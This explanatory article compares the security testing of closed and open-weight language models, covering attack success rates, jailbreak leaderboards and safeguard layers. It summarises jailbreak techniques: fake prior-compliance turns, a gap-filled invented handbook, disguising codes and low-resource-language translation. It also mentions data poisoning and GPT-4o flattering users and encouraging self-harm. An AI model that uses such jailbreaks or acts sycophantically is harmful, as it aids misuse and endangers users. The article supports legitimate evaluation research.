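# Why closed language models such as GPT-4 and Claude get more security testing than open-weight models

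## What are open and closed models, and what does a security benchmark measure?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, computer code and other output in response to a request. The company that builds one can keep it on its own computers and sell access, or publish it for anyone to download. The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading GPT and Claude models closed. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI in China have published many of their models, as Meta in the United States has with Llama. Researchers, governments and the companies themselves run security tests to measure how easily someone can misuse or manipulate a model, and how capable it is at tasks such as hacking. Whether closed models get more of this testing is hard to settle because "open" and "testing" each cover several different things.

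### Downloading a model or sending it requests

The main thing a company publishes or withholds is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly as the program processes enormous amounts of text, and the finished numbers determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has a leading model's parameters has the result of training that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts.

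A customer of a closed model never receives its weights. The customer types into an app such as ChatGPT, or writes software that sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the developer's computers run the model and return an answer. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own or rented machines and inspect or change any of its weights without telling the developer, though running the largest models takes expensive hardware and some expertise.

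The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven levels of access, starting with models that no outsider can use. Some services let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) without giving them the parameters. People usually call such a model closed, and the term fits any model whose parameters are private and which outsiders can use only through a service the developer controls or licenses.

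The labels "open" and "closed" apply to individual models, not to companies. OpenAI published the parameters of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 while keeping its GPT-5 models closed. A closed model can also become open later. When Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then widened access and opened an API, and published the parameters last. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, uses that release as an example of caution, because nobody can close a model again after others have copied it.

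A downloaded model also stays the same, whereas a developer can change the model behind a service at any time. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) treats undocumented changes as an obstacle to science, since nobody can repeat a test on a model that its provider has since modified. Even documented changes cause confusion. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI put updated GPT-5.6 models into ChatGPT but left the July versions running in Codex, its programming tool. The system card for the update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), distinguishes two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol by month. (A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests.) If a test result for "GPT-5.6 Sol" gives no date or version, readers can't tell which model was tested.

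### Open-weight is less than open-source

Companies and journalists often call any downloadable model "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the established definition of open-source software, has a stricter definition for AI. Everyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data they cannot legally share, but they must still describe where it came from and how they selected and filtered it.

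Parameters alone do not meet this standard, and most well-known downloadable models come with little else. Meta's Llama models fall short because their licence restricts what people may do with them, and because Meta released code for running them but not for training them.

An outsider without the training data cannot search it for planted material. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on technical safeguards, warns that as few as 250 malicious documents can be enough to let an attacker trigger unwanted behaviour later. But a person who wants to strip out a model's protections needs only the parameters, not the training data. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that licence terms offer weak protection, citing an allegation that Chinese military users had adopted Meta's models despite an explicit prohibition.

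### Two kinds of test under one name

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so that testers can compare models. "Security benchmark" covers tests of two quite different properties.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Suppose a tester builds twenty practice websites on an isolated computer, plants one known flaw in each, and hides a password that the model can reach only by exploiting the flaw. The model has an hour per website. If it retrieves fourteen passwords, it scores 70%.

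A safeguard evaluation measures whether a model and the protections around it prevent a prohibited use. Suppose a restaurant chain's chat assistant has the recipes for twenty house sauces and instructions never to disclose them. Testers try to coax out each recipe with tactics such as flattery, trick questions and invented emergencies. Every recipe they obtain is a failure of the safeguards.

A model can do well on one test and badly on the other. A model that gives away all twenty recipes may be too weak to help someone break into websites, and a highly skilled model may reveal none of the recipes. A model that refuses to attack the practice websites scores zero, so a tester who does not read the transcripts may mistake the refusal for a lack of skill.

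Developers and government testers generally report a model's capabilities separately from how well its safeguards work. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model reached "Critical", a threshold on the company's own scale of dangerous abilities, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI then describes strengthening its protections in response, but the capability finding does not depend on whether those protections work. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, asks developers in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* to state what their safeguards must prevent, and by which attackers, before gathering evidence that the safeguards work.

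Academic usage of "safety" is broader than security. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of safety evaluation, includes toxic language, bias, truthfulness and robustness against manipulation. Only robustness concerns security in the ordinary sense, so a model's reputation for "safety" may rest on the other topics.

### How testers compute an attack success rate

Safeguard evaluations usually report a percentage called the attack success rate. The name is slightly misleading. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rate is normally the share of goals that attackers reached, however many attacks each goal took.

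In the restaurant example there are twenty goals, one per recipe. A tester who asks once for each and obtains four has an attack success rate of 4/20, or 20%. Now let the tester try five times per recipe, and count a recipe as lost if any of the five attempts works. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance, all five fail with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, which is about 0.33. The expected rate is therefore about 67%. Nothing about the assistant has changed. For a chance *p* per attempt and *K* attempts, the formula is:

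1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

The size of the jump depends on how the weakness is spread across requests. If four recipes leak every time and the other sixteen never do, five attempts still give 20%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect when they raised the setting that controls how random the answers are in two of Meta's older Llama 2 models. The average one-attempt rate stayed near 20% except at the highest settings, but more requests had a small chance of success, and the rate for the best of 49 attempts climbed.

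Even a small weakness produces a high attack success rate if the attacker gets enough attempts. A 1% chance of success per attempt becomes roughly 60% over 90 attempts and 98% over 392. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% with 392 tries at each request, while its rival scored 31% with only one. The number of attempts also matters when interpreting the finding in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, that would correspond to about 7% for a single try.

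A person or program must also judge whether each attempt succeeded. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attack methods on three open-weight models, using fifty harmful requests per model for each method. One method translated the requests into languages that models have had little training in, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A simple judge that counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success gave this method 144 out of 150. A language model that assessed whether the answers were specific and convincing gave it 4. The researchers read the 50 selected answers from one model and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

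Judges can also err more often on one model than on another, which matters when comparing closed and open-weight models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example where two systems each fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from both. Even though its accuracy is the same, the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, so the reported failure rates are 46% and 60%, a 14-point gap where no real gap exists. An attack success rate is nearly impossible to interpret without the number of attempts and the method of judging.

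### The layers around a closed service, and what survives a download

Readers also need to know how much protection stood between the tester and the model. Developers of closed services use what security engineers call defence in depth, combining several safeguards so that if one fails, others remain.

The innermost layer is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline certain requests. The effect is stored in the parameters, so anyone who downloads the model gets it too. Further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo it, so an open-weight model also needs a tampering evaluation, which tests the model after someone has deliberately changed its parameters. Removing hazardous material from the training data also still has an effect after release, because the resulting gaps in the model's knowledge remain in the downloaded parameters. Tse and colleagues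 rank this removal among the most durable defences available. Their claim in the same framework that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release is therefore slightly too strong.

Filters are separate programs that check the requests sent to a model and the answers it produces. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI uses a fast filter to scan every GPT-5.6 conversation for material related to biological, chemical or computer attacks. On the two stronger GPT-5.6 models, another filter watches the model's internal computations while it writes, and can pause an answer and pass it to a separate model that releases or withholds it. Developers can also publish filters alongside an open-weight model. These help prevent accidents, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight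 AI Model Risk Management*, describe them as trivial for a user to disable.

A developer can monitor accounts only if it can see who is asking for what. At OpenAI, suspicious behaviour can trigger an automated review of a user's other conversations, then a review by staff, then a suspension or ban. The company can also give vetted organisations versions with fewer safeguards. Once a model has been downloaded, the developer can do none of this because it sees neither the conversations nor the users. A business that hosts an open-weight model for its customers can add its own filters and monitoring, but the original developer cannot guarantee that protection.

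Finally, the developer of a closed model can withdraw it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month and OpenAI could not recall. Stopping downloads can still slow a model's spread, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, but existing copies keep working.

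When sent to a closed service, the same fifty requests therefore test both the model's training and any filters the developer has switched on, whereas with a downloaded model they usually test only the training. A lower attack success rate for the closed service is good for its customers, but it does not show that the developer trained the model better.

### Four ways to count attention

"More testing" could refer to at least four things, and a model can have plenty of one and none of another.

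Inclusion in research papers is the easiest to count, though it still takes some care. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of the models that scientists mention in their papers, extracted the model names before classifying each model as open-weight or proprietary, so that assumptions about openness could not affect which names it picked up. Some model families include both downloadable and closed releases, so the study did not automatically count a model as open-weight when a paper gave only the family name. A mention shows that scientists used or discussed a model, but they may not have tested its security.

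Developers publish the results of their own tests mainly in system cards. In the July 2026 card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that two of the three models could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, and describes the safeguards it adopted for each model. A developer can test its models with access that no outsider has, but it also decides which tests to run and which results to publish.

When a third-party evaluator tests a model before release, someone other than the developer makes some of those decisions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* argues that independent evaluations can give a fuller picture than developers' own testing, and that developers can use the feedback to block specific attacks. Before release, an outside evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to test any model, even one that will later be free to download.

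Press coverage measures the interest of editors and readers. A count of headlines gives equal weight to articles about independent tests, company announcements and disputes between executives. The DeepLearning.AI article on GPT-5.6 contains OpenAI's own description of the model's protections and OpenAI's own performance results, so it adds publicity but no new security test.

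## Do closed models really receive more attention?

Closed models mostly don't receive more attention in scientific papers. Researchers who compare several models now usually include at least one open-weight model. Prominent safety rankings do so less consistently. The gap is widest in what developers publish about their own tests, although one leading closed model does no better there than the open-weight ones.

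### Which models scientists use

Zackary Okun Dunivin of the University of Stuttgart released *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* in August 2026. It is the first large count of the models researchers work with. Dunivin searched 21.3 million full-text articles for 159 model names and their many spellings, then grouped the names into 98 families, so that GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini both count as GPT.

A model's name in a paper doesn't show that the authors used the model. "Solar" usually refers to sunlight, not the language model SOLAR, and many authors mention GPT only when they review earlier work. Dunivin therefore trained small classifiers to read each passage and exclude words that did not refer to a model, models that the authors discussed but did not use, and disclosures that a chatbot had helped with the paper. That left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. The classifier that separated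 use from mention matched its reference labels 89% of the time, so it will have misclassified some papers, but errors of that size are unlikely to explain the changes Dunivin found.

About 40% of the papers used a single family of models, often as a tool for another task, such as classifying text. Among these papers, GPT's share fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026. Alibaba's Qwen rose to 22.0%, and open-weight families together reached 44.0%, almost the same as GPT's share. Claude accounted for 4.0%, less than half the share of Meta's Llama.

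The remaining 60% used two or more families, and these papers are the most likely to be comparing models. In 2026, 87.2% of them included at least one open-weight family. GPT appeared in 64.6%, Qwen in 62.1%, and Claude in 24.4%, behind Llama, Google's Gemini and DeepSeek. Across both groups, about 72% of the 2026 papers used an open-weight model. The belief that researchers study GPT and Claude and neglect the rest was roughly right about GPT in 2023, but these figures don't support it for Claude.

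The use of Chinese open-weight models varies greatly with where a paper's authors work. After adjusting for date and research field, Dunivin estimates that a single-family paper from a Chinese institution had a 37.1% chance of using one in 2026, compared with 9.2% for a paper with no visible link to China. Someone who reads mainly American and European research will therefore see these models less often than the worldwide totals suggest.

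The study counts all research that uses language models, not just security tests. Medicine is the main topic of about one in eight single-family papers, and a hospital team that uses Qwen to sort patient records adds as much to Qwen's total as a team that tries to make it explain how to build a bomb. Most multi-family papers are in computer science, but that field also includes translation, programming and many other topics. The 87.2% figure shows that researchers have open-weight models at hand and know how to run them, but it doesn't measure how often they attack them.

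### Who is missing from the rankings

A ranking usually covers only a few models, so each omission matters more. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, launched its AI Security Leaderboard on 29 July 2026 with four models, all closed: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

The leaderboard estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable jailbreak, a technique that makes a model answer requests it would normally refuse. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. One block is an invented technical handbook with gaps in a late chapter, which the model is asked to fill in. Others are fake earlier conversations in which the model had already complied,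 or simple codes that disguise the request. A program combined blocks at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester assembled another 500 by hand.

The researchers tested these attacks using 360 harmful requests, divided equally among chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Trying every attack on every request would have taken too many resources, so they first tried each attack on a small number of requests and kept only the attacks that did well. They called a jailbreak "universal" if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of the five fields.

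Of the 1,000 random attacks, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. At those rates, an attacker would spend about $58 to find one for Grok and $278 to find one for Gemini. Of the tester's 500 hand-built attacks, 385 were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini. Neither set produced a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that finding one by this method, if one exists, would probably cost more than $14,000.

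The prices are rough because they assume an attacker who uses FAR.AI's own tools and leave out attacks that adapt to the target's answers. Those attacks can be especially effective against well-defended models but cost much more to run. Timm and colleagues also checked the automated judge against human reviewers on 600 responses and found that it missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures, so the true counts for Grok and Gemini are probably higher. But $14,000 is about 240 times $58, too large a gap for any plausible correction to close.

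The researchers also tested three older models from the same companies, which were all closed too. They describe their selection as the latest flagships of four leading providers.

An open-weight model, a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, nevertheless drafted many of the harmful requests. Three others, from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, then rated the more technical requests because closed models frequently refused to.

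The leaderboard compares only four closed models, which does not fit well with FAR.AI's main argument for it. FAR.AI reasons that an attacker refused by one model will try another, so everyone's security depends on the weakest capable model within reach. Its researchers had a candidate for that weakest model in their own laboratory, an open-weight model that was already jailbroken, but the leaderboard gives no price for breaking it. FAR.AI did examine that model's safeguards separately in *Security Stress Test*, so it has not ignored open-weight models. But anyone who reads only the leaderboard will think Grok is the cheapest leading model to break, when it is only the cheapest of the four compared.

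HELM Safety, a Stanford University benchmark, has also had gaps in coverage, but the gaps do not match the division between open and closed models. Its five tests cover refusal of harmful requests, resistance to hostile ones, social bias, and needless refusal of harmless questions. On 3 November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected the scores for eight companies' models. Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had none.

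Both companies publish many of their models, but only one of those two blanks is for an open-weight model. The other is for Qwen3-Max, which is closed. HELM had scored two of the three open-weight models on the list, Llama 4 Maverick (0.91 out of 1) and DeepSeek R1 (0.87), and four of the five closed ones. This difference in coverage is too small to mean anything.

Seven months later, the open-weight gap was gone. The table in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), with scores from 31 May, includes the open-weight models DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Mistral Large 3. The only blank is for Muse Spark, a closed model from Meta. The index also reports three other collections of safety tests. All three open-weight models have overall scores in each, but Muse Spark is missing from all of them.

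| Model | Access | Average | HarmBench (refusing harmful requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Max Preview | closed | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | closed | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Grok 4.3 | closed | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| GLM 5.1 | open-weight | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open-weight | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Mistral Large 3 | open-weight | 0.67 | 0.47 |
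| Muse Spark | closed | no score | no score |

*HELM Safety scores that the Future of Life Institute retrieved on 31 May 2026. Higher is safer.*

Gemini 3.1 Pro's average is 0.87 only if its score of 0.00 on the bias test is left out. With the zero included, the average would be about 0.70, below GLM and DeepSeek. Leaving it out could be reasonable, because a zero on a test where rivals mostly score well may reflect a fault in the testing rather than extreme bias. But the other models' averages include the bias test, and a reader who sees only the summary row would not know that Gemini's was calculated differently. Inclusion in a benchmark also guarantees very little about security, since a model can gain or lose several places on bias alone.

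### What developers publish about their own tests

Closed models have a clear lead here. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a July 2025 paper by Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, compared what developers had reported about seven systems. The researchers looked for both capability evaluations, run before the developer added safeguards, and evaluations of the safeguards.

OpenAI had reported both on the abilities of o1, one of its reasoning models, without safeguards and on how well its safeguards performed. Anthropic had reported only on abilities without safeguards for Claude 3.5, and Google only on safeguard performance for Gemini 1.5. Among the open-weight models, Meta addressed chemical, biological and nuclear risks for Llama 3.1 in one vague sentence, which said it had not detected a meaningful increase in what malicious users could do. Alibaba provided basic safeguard tests for Qwen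 2.5, and the researchers found no safety evaluation for DeepSeek R1.

The closed models were ahead, but by less than a simple ranking of the companies might suggest. OpenAI had not yet published a safety report for the newer model behind its Deep Research product, and only o1 had both halves of the evidence. Although Bowen and colleagues criticised open-weight developers for publishing too little, they ran their own small demonstration on four closed models and no open-weight ones. GPT-4o complied with half of their dangerous chemistry requests, while o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with fewer than 15%.

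Those models are now obsolete, but the difference in reporting remains. For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute searched documents from nine companies, up to 3 June, for tests of dangerous abilities in their flagship models. It looked at five areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, automated AI research, deceptive or misaligned behaviour, and manipulation of people.

OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 is one of the fuller accounts. Its biology tests include 350 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments and 108 short-answer questions on laboratory procedures that OpenAI had also given to 19 scientists with doctorates. For hacking, the model had to break into 15 simulated computer networks. Several outside groups, including the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, contributed their own tests. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7 includes sessions in which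 nine biologists and two chemists probed the model for help with known weapons.

For DeepSeek V4 and Mistral Large 3, both open-weight, the institute found nothing in any of the five areas. For Z.ai's GLM-5, it found one relevant number, a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. Anthropic used CyberGym in its assessment of hacking risk, but Z.ai reported its score as a measure of skill, and the institute did not count it as a risk assessment.

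This split doesn't quite match the divide between closed and open-weight models. Five of the six closed flagships came with published tests, while the three open-weight models had none apart from that single CyberGym score. The sixth closed model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max, also had none. The split matches the developer's country more closely. All five models with substantial reports come from American companies, counting Google DeepMind as part of Google, and the four without come from China and France.

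Separating the two explanations would require an American company that publishes the weights of its best model, and the index includes none. OpenAI and Google release open-weight models, gpt-oss and Gemma, but the institute classes both as below the frontier and did not assess them in this comparison. It also did not assess Alibaba's downloadable Qwen models. The index therefore shows that three leading open-weight models had thin documentation, but it does not show whether the same was true of the most widely used open-weight family in Dunivin's count.

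Meta has released both open-weight and closed models, which allows a comparison within one company. It wrote one sentence on some of the gravest risks for Llama 3.1, whose weights it published, and more than fifty pages on chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control for the closed Muse Spark. But Muse Spark is also a later and stronger model, and California now requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. For these reasons, Meta might well have written a longer report for an open-weight model in 2026.

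The reports on closed models are also incomplete. None of the nine companies reported a controlled trial of whether people with access to its current flagship model do better at dangerous tasks than people without it. The institute's reviewers gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind only a C+ for risk assessment. Meta received a D+ and xAI, the developer of Grok, a D−, while DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral failed.

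A company whose report mentions no tests may still have run some and kept the results private, which is one reason to treat published evaluations as a measure of disclosure rather than effort. For outsiders, though, unpublished tests are much the same as no tests, because they cannot check them or build on them.

Open-weight releases from the summer of 2026 suggest that some developers are changing their habits. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August 2026 Z.ai said GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. According to the company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, it ran CyberGym inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with the model at its highest reasoning setting, no web access and no time limit. That is enough detail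 for another laboratory to attempt the same test, although CyberGym evaluates the model's capabilities rather than its safeguards.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, took a different approach in July with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), compares the model's abilities with its rivals' and leaves further details of training and evaluation to a technical report due with the weights. People could use the model through Moonshot's service from the first day, before the report or the weights had appeared. American and British government institutes also tested K3 that month, according to the article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so a model whose developer emphasizes its abilities can still attract serious outside attention.

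Some developers of open-weight models report on social impacts in more detail than OpenAI or Anthropic. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 reports that developers had issued with their models, rating each from 0 to 3 for detail on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. Meta, with its Llama models, averaged 1.18 and DeepSeek 0.77, compared with 0.74 for OpenAI and 0.51 for Anthropic. Two other open-weight developers, Z.ai and Mistral, were near the bottom with 0.29 and 0.32.

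Most of these topics are not about security, and the scores measure detail rather than quality. But the scores make it harder to argue that companies that release their weights are simply careless about documentation. The closed developers lead only on dangerous abilities, for which OpenAI and Anthropic have built their own systems of thresholds and safeguards. Reuel and colleagues also collected 248 sources published after the models were released, most of them by outsiders. American models received the most outside evaluation, followed by Chinese models. The researchers attribute this mainly to popularity.

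### Counting models, test by test

Some security and safety evaluations cover mostly or only open-weight models. Tech Against Terrorism, which works to stop terrorists from exploiting the internet, included 23 open-weight models and 4 closed ones in a pilot benchmark. Arena, which runs public rankings of AI models, listed 15 open-weight models and no closed ones in a ranking of agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) assessed only open-weight models.

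Other evaluations include both open-weight and closed models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 46 open-weight and 26 closed models as controllers for robots that look after patients. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, illustrated its argument with six open-weight and four closed systems. The security company F5 ranks 31 models, and its article *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* discusses the rankings of open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

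Any count of tests on closed and open models depends on how each study labels the models. *aiXamine* (2026), which ran 46 tests across 121 models, lists DeepSeek R1 as proprietary, although DeepSeek has published the weights. The researchers tested proprietary models through their developers' services and ran open-weight models on their own machines, so the label may reflect how they accessed R1. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) also tested a DeepSeek model through an online service, but classed it as open.

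A tally also counts every model equally. *When Choices Become Risks* tested nine closed models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. Four of its five open-weight models had between four and eight billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer. Kimi K3 is several hundred times that size. A study can therefore include both kinds of model while comparing closed flagships with the smallest open-weight releases. Such a comparison gives little evidence about the open-weight models closest in ability to the leading closed ones.

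The table below shows how much the balance between closed and open-weight models varies across evaluations. These evaluations are examples, not a random sample, so adding up the columns would not show which kind of model receives more testing overall.

| Evaluation | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Leaderboard at launch, July 2026 (Timm and colleagues) | 0 | 4 |
| HELM Safety, models with scores, November 2025 (Future of Life Institute) | 2 | 4 |
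| HELM Safety, models with scores, May 2026 (Future of Life Institute) | 3 | 5 |
| *When Choices Become Risks* | 5 | 9 |
| *EvalSafetyGap* | 6 | 4 |
| *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* | 46 | 26 |
| Tech Against Terrorism pilot | 23 | 4 |
| Arena agent ranking | 15 | 0 |

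## Why do researchers and reporters turn first to GPT and Claude?

Most papers that compare models now include an open-weight one, but people still turn first to GPT and Claude when they ask how dangerous AI has become. Four common explanations are each partly true: closed models are the most capable, far more people use them, researchers are used to them, and their failures make news. Capability is the best reason to test closed models first, but it applies only to some kinds of test.

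### Dangerous abilities appear in closed models first

Since 2023, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked how well models can hack, and the most capable models in its tests have consistently been closed. Its first published analysis of how far open-weight models trail, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, came out only in July 2026.

AISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open-weight models that looked likely to be the best at hacking when they came out. It gave them 70 short tasks, such as breaking into a website or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. Eighteen of the tasks suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 call for roughly one to three years in the field, 19 for three to ten years, and eight for more than ten. The models had five attempts at each task and could process up to 2.5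 million tokens (words or fragments of words) per attempt.

AISI also tested the models in simulated computer networks, where they had to plan and carry out a long attack without help. In a network called The Last Ones, the model starts with access to a company's system and must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

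| Open-weight model | 70 short tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | level with Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | level with Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

*Results from AISI's July 2026 comparison.*

AISI concluded from these results that leading open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months. In its unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

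The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek V4-Pro. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model at hacking in its day. V4-Pro's lag on long attacks must therefore have been more than seven months.

AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled, but it's unclear from the step counts alone whether it lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The networks also had no active defenders. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underrates them slightly. The models' safeguards barely interfered with testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a short task, but the testers got past that by retrying a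 few times.

Other estimates also put the lag in months, but the number depends on the date the tester counts from. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in October in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind on hacking. That model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch's index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Counting from GLM-5.3's announcement in August gives a lag of four to five months on the same scores, close to AISI's result for short tasks. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

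*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) shows the same effect for general ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed models when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although its score had not changed. The real lag may be longer, because developers could have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

AISI found that open-weight models' lag was narrowing in hacking, but it hasn't clearly narrowed in general ability. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind at its release in 2024, while Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind in December 2026. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, up from three in its earlier estimate.

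In July, AISI warned that it could not predict from its figures whether open-weight models would match the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) partly answered that question. On three new networks with stronger defences, the open-weight Kimi model performed about as well as a closed Claude model from June. Neither finished the hardest network, and AISI concluded that the gap between open-weight and closed models had broadly held.

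### Is it right to test the most capable models first?

For defenders to get early warning of new hacking abilities, someone has to test the models where those abilities appear first, and those have been closed models. The results also help defenders judge later models. Opus 4.6's results on AISI's short tasks, available in February, gave a good idea of what GLM-5.2 could do in June.

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is the best example of this argument in practice. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Mythos Preview was the first model able to build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish by itself. Anthropic gave it to a limited group of trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano and colleagues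 tested GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, and found strong abilities of the same kind.

The researchers work for Anthropic, which has an interest in making its own caution look wise and a competitor's release look careless. But Epoch's scores support the timing. Epoch rated GLM-5.3 slightly below Mythos Preview, at 160 against 165, so defenders may have had slightly more than five months before an equally capable open-weight model arrived.

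A head start of a few months is of little use to an organisation that can't act in that time. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous models openly, points out that hospitals can't change tactics in a week as ransomware gangs can.

The lag is also an average, and it can be badly wrong for a particular model. Kimi K3 was about three months behind on general ability when it came out in July, so someone who assumed the same small gap in hacking would have expected it to come close to the leading American models. Only testing Kimi K3 itself could have revealed that it was far behind them in hacking. In a joint British and American government test, it scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study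 shows*).

The capability argument fails completely for safeguards. Although tests of Claude's abilities in April may help predict GLM's abilities in September, tests of Claude's safeguards provide no information about GLM's. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's protections between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that never worked on the protected Claude models. Nobody could have predicted that difference from the models' release dates.

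The same ability can also be more dangerous in an open-weight model than in the closed one where it first appeared, because attackers can use it unmonitored and often more cheaply. On short tasks that both models always solved, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An evaluator with time to test only one model should probably still look for new dangerous abilities in the strongest closed one. But the strongest open-weight model needs its own test a few months later, when the closed model's lead is shrinking, and that lead in capability is no reason to leave open-weight models out of comparisons of safeguards.

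### Closed services have more known users

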